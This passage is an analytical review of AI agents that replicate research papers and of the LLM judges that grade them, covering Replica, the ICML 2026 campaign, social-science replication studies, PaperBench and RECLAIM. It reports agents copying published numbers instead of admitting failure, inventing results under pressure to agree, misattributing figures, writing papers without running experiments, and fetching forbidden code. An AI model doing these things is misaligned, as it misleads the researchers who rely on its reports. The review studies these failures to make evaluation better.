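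The experiment lacks a control agent with the same amount of closed-ended training. Falck and colleagues could have trained a second copy of Qwen3.6-27B on tasks with a fixed metric, using the same harness, coding agent and number of runs. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) offers a suitable method, applying reinforcement learning to research agents on Kaggle-style problems. If the second copy replicated held-out papers as well as Faraday does, general practice with the tools would explain the gain. If it improved only on the closed-ended tasks, the case for training on replication would be much stronger. Testing Claude and GPT-5.5 in Faraday's role, each directing a coding agent, would also help.

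Falck and colleagues don't treat Faraday's failures as evidence against the original papers, because it failed to replicate several results that they believe are sound. They think few, if any, of the results in Replica fail to replicate, because its papers are well regarded and highly cited, but they warn that a much larger collection would include some. Training would then need judges that recognise such results and reward agents for reporting them honestly. The researchers also disclose that they or people they know wrote some of the papers in Replica.

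### Other models trained on papers

Falck and colleagues see replication as the start of a longer curriculum. In their announcement of Faraday, they suggest removing more than one figure from each paper, varying the resources and eventually inventing the papers. Other projects from the second half of 2026 also turn papers into tasks, but not for replication. *PaperGym* (2026) trains a small model to write research plans and rewards it with rubrics derived from papers. *RSI-Forge* (2026) builds research tasks from papers in several disciplines but does not train on the resulting runs.

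In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) trained the model closest to Faraday, with the aim of improving on published methods. Other agents first reproduced the methods of 1,000 papers, usually at a reduced scale, and turned each into a task with fixed measures of success. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to propose improvements, and GPT-5.6 Sol implemented Qwen3-8B's ideas for ten held-out papers. The median idea scored 41 before training and 106 afterwards, on a scale where 0 matches the reproduced method and 100 is the typical size of the changes that leading models achieved.

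Lu and colleagues based the reward on measured results, so their model could not raise its score by pleasing a judge. This was possible because each task had a metric to beat, and in that sense the training was closed-ended. An agent that has to decide for itself whether it has tested a paper's claim has no such metric, so Falck and colleagues had to rely on a judge for that kind of work.

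## Public campaigns and replication in other sciences

The papers in Replica are famous, and Falck and colleagues trusted nearly all of their results. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, volunteers in a public campaign used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference, which were too new to have that kind of reputation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the campaign with alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers.

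### Nineteen days of ICML papers

For each paper, a participant published a logbook, a public record with a page of evidence for each main claim. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, written for Hugging Face that August, Abid reported that 1,221 participants had produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The logbooks covered 35,908 claims, or about five per logbook.

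The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. It judged at least one claim false or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers (11%).

The 51% figure uses a low bar of one verified claim out of five, and the papers below it aren't necessarily wrong. Many claims stayed unresolved because the authors hadn't released something the experiment needed, or because the participant had tested the claim only at a small scale. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, let them use the authors' code if it existed and told them to attempt an independent reproduction if it didn't. The totals combine both kinds of work, so they can't show how much having the code helped.

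### What earned points

Participants competed on a leaderboard. Under the rules from Hugging Face (2026), fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper, but they had a reason to avoid inconclusive verdicts, even honest ones.

The guide allowed toy experiments only when the real ones were unavailable or infeasible, and participants had to explain why. Participants could also replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. This kept costs down, but a result that holds for one language model may not hold for another.

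Some toy experiments had almost nothing to do with the claims they were meant to test. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about AgentSelect, a dataset for recommending agents to users. The only experiment was to give Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, of which it solved four. In the logbook, JIghomena cited this result as toy-scale support for five claims, including the claim that AgentSelect contains 111,179 queries, and estimated that the work was worth five points. The judge may have rejected these self-assessments.

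The rules also rewarded covering many papers. A commenter replying to ProCreations, the participant in second place, rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records. By this unofficial count, the leader had 363 logbooks that scored and ProCreations had 352, which is 18 or 19 papers a day for 19 days. At that rate, a participant could give little personal attention to each paper.

### Falsified claims and conflicting verdicts

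A claim can be false as written without the research behind it being wrong. *Falsification logbook*, one of ProCreations's logbooks, lists all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false. The agent did a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's tables and figures and never ran a language model. The paper gives one fall in accuracy as 39.7%, but its data show a fall of 39.7 percentage points, which is 60.4% in relative terms. The error is worth correcting, but accuracy still fell, and by more than the paper's wording implied. Other discrepancies were more serious. For example, the paper ranks three results for problems below a certain size, but according to the logbook the figures come from problems of all sizes, and the ranking reverses for the small ones.

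The commenter found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. They came from 240 papers, very close to Abid's 242. Of ProCreations's 267 falsifications, 142 concerned claims marked as verified in someone else's logbook.

One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical result about a range of values of a quantity α, including the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint at 60 network widths and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, and attributed a near miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each one's evidence supported its conclusion. As the commenter put it, the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper". The endpoint test was more informative, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement.

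Abid reports that reviewers later disproved some of the claimed falsifications. Even a small rate of such mistakes could affect many papers. The average paper had three logbooks with about five claims each, or about 15 verdicts. If every paper was right, but 2% of verdicts wrongly called a claim false and those errors were independent, 26% of papers would still have at least one claim wrongly called false. Real errors probably cluster in certain papers and logbooks, and some falsifications were sound, but the 23% is not an estimate of how many ICML papers contain errors.

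The real mistakes that the campaign uncovered may be its most useful result. They included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function whose code did not match the theory. In another paper, padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long) had distorted the evaluation. Some claims held in short experiments but failed in longer ones. When the organisers contacted authors, several confirmed the findings and began making corrections. An agent used to find mistakes doesn't need to be right most of the time if somebody checks its findings before anyone acts on them.

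### What volunteers chose to do

Participants chose their own papers, agents and level of effort, so the campaign can't provide a success rate for agents or a failure rate for papers. By the commenter's count, the judge verified 91% of the 1,941 claims in the leader's logbooks, but about half of all papers in the campaign had no verified claims. These totals don't show whether the leader had a better agent, chose easier papers or learned what the judge accepted.

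Money also influenced what people could try. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organisers had allocated all 750 grants of GPU credit by the third day. Anyone who joined later had to find their own computing, which would have favoured theory papers and small experiments. Participants had to publish their agent's session record only if they wanted one of two special prizes, so outsiders may not be able to tell how many attempts came before a reported match.

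Having the same agents attempt every paper in a fixed set avoids most of these problems. Researchers have done this in the social sciences, where papers leave out different kinds of details. Economists and political scientists often analyse existing data with the statistical programs Stata or R. A typical result is a regression coefficient, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another, along with a standard error, which indicates the estimate's uncertainty. Few of these analyses need a GPU. An agent is more likely to misjudge which observations the authors dropped or what the number 2 means in a column of survey answers.

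### Social science with the authors' code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the original code and data for 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Most of the papers came from general science journals such as Nature and Science. The researchers removed titles and authors' names, and wrote 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient or reading a value from a plot. They ran the code themselves three times and kept only results that were identical each time. The exception was a set of ten tasks that lacked necessary material, for which the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

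Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness got 62.1%. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent completed every task for it. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 78.0% of the papers and GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 35.8%.

The researchers had already confirmed that the code worked, so a wrong answer was usually the agent's fault. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because it could not install a missing R package or fix a file path that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code solved every such problem. When Codex did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, so setup problems explain only part of the difference between the two agents.

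Remembering the papers probably explains little of Claude Code's success. It did about as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, and it could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11% of the papers from their anonymised files. But on CORE-Bench's social-science tasks, both agents scored 100% when they could see who wrote the papers, and 88.9% (Claude Code) and 76.5% (Codex) when they couldn't. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents had partly been retrieving answers. Codex also left far more tasks unfinished when the papers were anonymised, so the anonymising may have removed something it needed to run the code.

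### Social science without it

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used a different set of 48 papers, all in economics and political science, and withheld the original code from the agents. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already reproduced each paper's published results by rerunning that code. A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods that left out the findings. The agents received this description instead of the paper, along with the data and copies of the results tables with every number blanked out. They had to write a Python program to fill in each table, although none of the original code was mainly in Python.

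This design has two advantages over most tests of replication from scratch. An agent can't adjust its analysis to match the published number, because it doesn't have that number. The researchers could also compare the tables cell by cell, so they didn't need a judge to score the results.

They tested seven combinations of model and harness. The best, GPT-5.4 in the open-source harness OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient (whether one quantity rises or falls with the other) right 91% of the time. The worst got 78%, and always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval.

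These percentages exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent produced 81% of the coefficients in the tables, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the total. Close numerical agreement was much rarer. Numbers within 2% of the original got an A, and other numbers within 20% got a B. Even the best agents averaged an A on only a little over a fifth of the tables, which required an A on at least half of the numbers they produced for each of those tables. They averaged a B or better on more than 60% of tables.

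Whether a replication should match a paper's exact values or only the sign of an effect depends on its purpose. Matching the sign may be enough to show that the paper's conclusion survives an independent analysis. It is weak evidence that the agent ran the analysis described in the paper, since several different regressions could give a positive coefficient. Some of the largest mismatches in value had trivial causes, such as an agent working in cents when the paper used dollars.

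### The agent's fault or the paper's?

Kohler and colleagues tried to trace each discrepancy to its source. An agent running GPT-5.4 compared the original code with the new code, and an auditing model then checked where the two had diverged. The most common source was a paper that omitted or misdescribed something in the code, followed by mistakes by the agents. Other sources included missing data and errors in the extracted descriptions. For the strongest agents, their own mistakes accounted for a fairly small share of the discrepancies.

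One paper did not explain how its dataset recorded party membership. Claude Code wrongly assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used here to check a regression, without specifying which version. Claude Code used its software library's default. OpenCode worked out which version the authors' Stata command produces and got closer to the published value.

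These are clear omissions, but the blame is hard to divide between the description and the agent, because a stronger agent sometimes filled the gap correctly from the same description. It may have looked more carefully at the data, known the field's conventions better, or made a lucky guess.

The automatic attribution was also inconsistent. One paper used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step, and several agents replaced it with something simpler. The system attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent not following the description, but attributed a very similar one by GPT-5.4, in the mini-SWE-agent harness, to the paper. Both agents had the same description, so the counts are only a rough guide. GPT-5.4 also did the attribution for its own runs, which could have biased the results toward faulting the paper instead of the agent.

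Comparing harnesses gives firmer evidence that the agents were partly responsible. Working from the same descriptions, GPT-5.4 got 91% of signs right in OpenCode but only 78% in mini-SWE-agent, a gap that vague papers can't explain. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations and read many more files. Its higher score seems to have come from this persistence, which helped it resolve ambiguities or recover from its own errors.

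Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents each attempt 20 of the papers three times. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the runs. But when the same agent estimated the same coefficient in two runs, the values differed by a statistically significant amount about half the time. A description that leaves a choice open would produce this kind of variation, and so would careless work.

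### Recognising a result that isn't there

All of Kohler and colleagues' papers had passed a check, so an agent could safely assume that there was a right answer to find. That assumption isn't safe when agents audit new research. Alizadeh and colleagues used ten impossible tasks to test whether agents could recognise when there was no right answer. They also repeated the experiment with the original paper included, and again with an instruction to try defensible alternatives and choose results that "most closely align" with the paper.

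| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the instruction to seek agreement | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the paper helped the agents a little overall, but it made both worse at admitting that a result could not be reproduced, because they copied the published number instead. Alizadeh and colleagues present the last row as evidence that agents give in to pressure to confirm a finding. This is plausible for Codex, but Claude Code did slightly better with the instruction than with the paper alone, so its decline seems to come from seeing the published answer. Each percentage is based on 30 attempts, with three runs of each of the ten tasks.

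Instructing Codex to seek agreement also cut the share of tasks it left unanswered from 17.8% to 0.5%. The instruction made Codex persist with broken code and invent results when there was no data to analyse.

*ReplicatorBench* poses a harder version of this problem. Its 39 studies come from SCORE, a large US government-funded project in which researchers retested published claims on new data. Twenty of the claims replicated under criteria the researchers had set in advance, and 19 did not. The agent plans the analysis, runs it on the new data and decides whether the claim held up. The benchmark supplies that data and usually code, and separately tests whether the agent can find the data online.

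GPT-5, released in August 2025, agreed with the human researchers on 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). OpenAI's o3 agreed on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5 mini on 19. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have agreed on 20. With so few studies, GPT-5's true rate could be from about 62% to 87%, but it almost certainly did better than guessing.

GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% for carrying out the analysis, so they rarely failed at running the code. But an agent could run its code and still reach the wrong conclusion. Sometimes it translated R code into Python and introduced a difference that changed the numbers. In other cases it departed from its plan or misread the output.

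Finding new data was the weakest step. Among the 19 studies whose data was available online, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 but every required source for only three. An agent replicating a machine-learning paper that uses a standard public dataset doesn't face this problem. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might search much better.

### Does withholding the code matter outside machine learning?

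Having the original papers' code appears to help agents reproduce results. Claude Code had that code in Alizadeh and colleagues' study and got 93.4% of the tasks right. In Kohler and colleagues' study, the agents worked without it, and the strongest reproduced only a little over 40% of coefficients exactly. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, and both included Claude Opus 4.6.

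The size of the gap is less certain because the studies used different papers. Alizadeh and colleagues asked roughly four questions per paper, while Kohler and colleagues compared whole tables, with more than 100 coefficients per paper on average. Kohler and colleagues' agents also had to start from the least processed data available. They worked from a summary that sometimes left out details from the paper, and might have done better with the full text.

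*ReplicatorBench* offers a closer comparison because it ran GPT-5 on the same studies with and without the human researchers' code. GPT-5 planned better without the code, apparently because it spent longer exploring the data, but its conclusions agreed with the human researchers' less often. Differences in difficulty between papers therefore don't fully explain the benefit of having code.

Scores in the physical sciences have been much lower. In ReplicationBench, an astrophysics benchmark from October 2025, the best model scored under 20%. A few months later, the best agent on PRBench's physics tasks scored 34%. That agent ran GPT-5.3-Codex, which Alizadeh et al. and Kohler et al. also tested, so older models can't explain the whole difference. But the tasks differ so much from those in social science that the low scores may have little to do with how well physicists describe their methods.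 A regression on a prepared dataset may take a few dozen lines of code and use a method found in thousands of other papers. An astrophysics result can depend on a long chain of calculations written for a single project, where one wrong choice early on can make every later step wrong.

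## Whether the grades can be trusted

Every success rate depends on what the grader counts as success, and the grader may be wrong. It may reject a sound replication, or penalise an agent for missing a number that the paper's own authors could not reproduce. Grading a replication from scratch takes much more judgement than grading CORE-Bench, whose questions have definite answers, and even CORE-Bench had faults in 31 of its 45 original tasks.

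### Why replication needs a judge

A program can check whether a number is within a tolerance, but it can't easily check whether the agent used the paper's method to get that number. Starace and colleagues split this question into small pass-or-fail criteria. Someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers used a language model as the grader.

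Their judge reads only part of each submission. If the code is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. For result criteria, it reads the logs and output files but not the source code, so an agent can get credit for a result it reached with the wrong method. The agent should then lose credit on the code criteria, however.

A judge's errors affect a success rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the judge rejects, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Then:

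observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time then appears to succeed 18% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 42% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the better agent is still ahead. Errors do more harm when they favour one agent. If two agents both succeed 10% of the time, and the judge still rejects 10% of successes but accepts 5% of one agent's failures and 15% of the other's, their observed rates will be 13.5% and 22.5%.

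The formula also gives a reason to doubt that harsh grading explains agents' low scores. When nine attempts in ten fail, the judge has nine times as many chances to accept a failure as to reject a success. It would understate the agent's success rate only if it rejected successes at more than nine times the rate at which it accepted failures. A judge told to be suspicious, such as RECLAIM's, could do this, but when success is this rare, most judging errors will raise the agent's score.

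### Three comparisons with human graders

PaperBench and RECLAIM both report their judge's agreement with humans as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the judge accepts that humans also accept, and recall is the share of items humans accept that the judge also accepts.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a judge accepts ten attempts, and humans accept eight of those plus four that the judge rejected, the judge's precision is 80%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 0.73.

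Falck and colleagues had people rank runs instead, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of runs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If one person ranks three runs A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

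| | PaperBench (JudgeEval) | RECLAIM | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether one criterion is met | Whether a whole run reproduced the result | The order of six runs |
| What humans graded | Partial replications of five papers | 396 runs | Ten tasks, in 76 rankings |
| Judge and humans | F1 0.83 | F1 0.82 | Tau 0.19 |
| Two humans | Human grades treated as correct | One grader per run | Tau 0.30 |
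| Two draws of the same judge | – | – | Tau 0.66 |

Salunkhe and colleagues compare their auditor's 0.82 with PaperBench's 0.83, but the two figures measure different things. A random judge scored 0.49 on JudgeEval. In RECLAIM, where only about 18% of runs succeeded, a coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.27, so the auditor's 0.82 is further above chance. But a wrong verdict in RECLAIM changes the whole result for that paper, whereas wrong verdicts on PaperBench's criteria can partly cancel out. With 400 equally weighted criteria and independent errors on 17% of them, the random error in a paper's score would be only about two percentage points.

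Averaging does not remove a consistent bias. PaperBench's judge can't have overscored weak submissions by much, because the lowest-scoring agent averaged just 2.6%. But a submission full of plausible code is harder to grade than a nearly empty one. Starace and colleagues want future work to test judges on submissions designed to fool them.

RECLAIM's human graders did not see the auditor's scores. If they accepted as many runs as the auditor did (73), an F1 of 0.82 means that both accepted about 60 of the same runs, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The overall success rate could then be right even with about 26 verdicts in dispute. The CQ-DINO verdict is debatable, for example, because the run scored 4 out of 10 despite obtaining exactly the published number. Only one person graded each run, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed.

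Replica's 0.19 looks much worse. Six runs make 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.19 means that the judge and a human agree on the order of about nine, when chance would give seven or eight. The figure is low partly because Falck and colleagues wanted to compare their rubric judge with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task, so they picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. Agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher, although the researchers also required the runs' scores to be well spread out, which should have made the ranking easier.

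Agreement between human experts is a fairer standard because it comes from the same ten tasks. Two experts agreed on only about ten pairs in 15. Under a simple model in which each expert independently sides with a shared consensus with the same probability on each pair, the reported figures imply that an expert sides with the consensus about 77% of the time and the judge about 67%. The judge's choices reflect some of what experts value, but they match the experts' shared opinion less often than another expert's would.

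It is also unclear whether the rubrics helped. The simpler judge's tau with humans was 0.15, barely below the rubric judge's 0.19. On pairs that the two judges ordered clearly differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). The rubrics did make the judge more consistent, since two draws of the rubric judge had a tau of 0.66 with each other, compared with 0.46 for the simpler judge.

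### When a different model does the judging

A consistent judge can still be wrong, and another equally consistent judge may disagree with it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the 135 agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up studies. The official judge was GPT-6 Astra, and the second was Claude Opus 5.5, with the same prompt and rubric but a different harness. When either judge graded a paper again, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria. Yet the second judge passed 12 of the 30 papers on research integrity, while the official judge passed six. Both judges graded the same files, unlike in the ICML campaign, where the conflicting verdicts came from logbooks with different evidence.

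Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents third. This order seems more dependable than the pass rates, though 30 papers are too few to establish it firmly. Claude's extra leniency was greatest towards Anthropic's agents, but the differences in leniency between the groups could be due to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which different judging models rated between 13.64% and 81.82% of one system's papers as comparable to human work.

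### Plausible write-ups with the wrong numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. People labelled 256 numbers, of which 211 were real results rather than settings or extraction errors. Fifty-three of these results lacked support. Only six were missing from the files, and the other 47 belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, the researchers estimated that such mismatches made up 81% of the unsupported results. One paper gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a timing record of 1.57 seconds.

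Such errors are hard to catch because the number does appear in the agent's files. A check that only searched for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Given the surrounding text and the three best-matching file entries, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

A judge that checks only a few numbers may miss a wider problem. The official judge had about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5, as an author, failed only 14% of them. The researchers also used a strict program that certifies a number only when the words around it match the label in a results file. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The program misses most sound numbers, so the other 86% aren't necessarily wrong, but it recognised sound numbers about equally well for Sol and the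 other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly and was less careful with the rest.

These were follow-up studies, not replications, and all came from one benchmark. But a replicating agent could easily make the same mistake, for instance by reporting its baseline's accuracy as the new method's. PaperBench's fresh run of the code would not necessarily reveal the mix-up. RECLAIM's auditor is more likely to find it, because it traces the reported number to the command that produced it. It also disregards the agent's own verdict, which is sensible given that agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73.

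Reviewers who see only the finished paper have even less to go on. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems, mostly using older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, outlines based on eight prize-winning ICML papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which 37 were long enough to review, and AI reviewers accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten and, in 59% of their reviews, reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

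The human reviewers may have missed problems too. One system, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, yet the reviewers reported unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate for any system they assessed. Some of its papers may not have needed experiments, since two of the eight originals were position papers. But neither the human nor the AI reviewers checked the work behind the manuscripts, and it can be hard to tell from a well-written paper that no work was done.

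Gaddipati and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.29) between the overall ratings from humans and AI reviewers. With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong. Human reviewers also saw only papers that the AI reviewers had accepted, and leaving out rejected papers tends to lower the correlation. The correlation for soundness alone was 0.77. The 59% figure is therefore better evidence than the overall correlation that AI reviewers let bad work through.

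### When the target is wrong

Even a perfect judge will give misleading grades if the paper's number is wrong. Starace and colleagues did not expect the original authors' code to score 100% on PaperBench, so the highest achievable score is unknown and probably differs between papers. If it were 70% on the three papers that PhDs attempted for 48 hours, their 41.4% would be 59% of the maximum, and o1's 26.6% would be 38%. Both would look more capable, but the PhDs' relative lead would be the same.

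RECLAIM has no human reproductions, so nobody knows how many of the 76 faithful runs that missed their targets were unlucky or had a faulty target. We can still ask how much this could matter by making the most generous assumption, that all 76 deserved to count as successes:

| What the authors released | Confirmed reproductions | If all 76 also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 31 of 136 (23%) | 55 of 136 (40%) |
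| Code but no weights | 29 of 132 (22%) | 66 of 132 (50%) |
| No code | 13 of 132 (10%) | 28 of 132 (21%) |

The success rates roughly double, so faulty targets and chance could account for a good deal of the apparent failure. But agents would still do much worse on papers without code, so wrong numbers in papers can't explain that gap. Wrong descriptions of methods might explain some of it, because a run that follows a wrong description may get a different failure label.

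### Contamination and the age of papers

Contamination usually makes agents look better at replication than they are. The authors' code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for the models they tested to have learned the solutions, but newer models may have. Agents can also find the code during a run. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified ten of 646 runs, but the search would have missed a copy at an address that wasn't on their list.

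Falck and colleagues are less worried about contamination in Replica, although its papers are famous. They argue that a model can't have memorised the process that produced a figure, because nobody recorded it, and that the agents usually work at a different scale from the original papers. This argument is good for the numbers but weaker for the method, because a model has probably seen hundreds of implementations of dropout, and an agent that remembers one doesn't have to work out what the original paper left out.

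Every agent that Falck and colleagues tested scored lower on more recent papers. They suggest that this is because models' training data contains less about recent papers, and because recent experiments tend to use more compute, which makes them harder to scale down to an hour. Subject may matter too, since the field has moved from classical machine learning, which was easiest for the agents, towards language models, which were hardest. The decline therefore can't be read as a measure of contamination. A better test would compare papers of similar size and subject from just before and just after a model's training data ends. Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear drop across that boundary in social science, but their agents had the original code and so had less need to rely on memory.

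Contamination can distort comparisons between older and newer models, or between papers with and without public code, but it can't explain why agents do badly.

### Which differences are large enough

The harm from withholding code is too large and too consistent for grading errors to explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the 34 RECLAIM papers that came with everything and four of the 33 that came without code. The judge's F1 of 0.82 suggests that it wrongly accepted about five of these results and wrongly rejected about five. These errors would erase the gap only if all the wrong acceptances were in the first group and all the wrong rejections in the second, which would leave nine reproduced papers in each. AutoExperiment, which compares numbers directly instead of using a judge, also found that agents did worse as more code was missing. The exact size of the effect is less certain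 because of contamination.

Two of PaperBench's findings also seem to hold despite possible grading errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the credit for code and 0.7% of the credit for results, and no plausible error rate would explain that gap. The second harness raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4%, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.7 points. Longer submissions may have given the judge more chances to award undeserved credit, but that probably doesn't account for the whole 11-point increase.

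Small gaps between agents are harder to trust. On PaperBench, GPT-4o scored 4.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2%. The standard errors are tiny, but they measure variation between runs and don't account for any preference the judge may have for one model's style. On RECLAIM's papers without code, Muse Spark had five reproductions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had four, and Salunkhe and colleagues rightly decline to rank such close pairs.

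Faraday's leads of 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5 on held-out tasks are among these small gaps. If Claude's average were 0.6, a 6% lead would be less than 0.04 on the judge's scale. The blind rankings that favoured Faraday covered only runs the judge had scored at least 0.2 higher. Averaging over 68 tasks with eight runs each removes most of the random noise, but a small, consistent bias in the judge toward Faraday's way of working could produce the whole lead.
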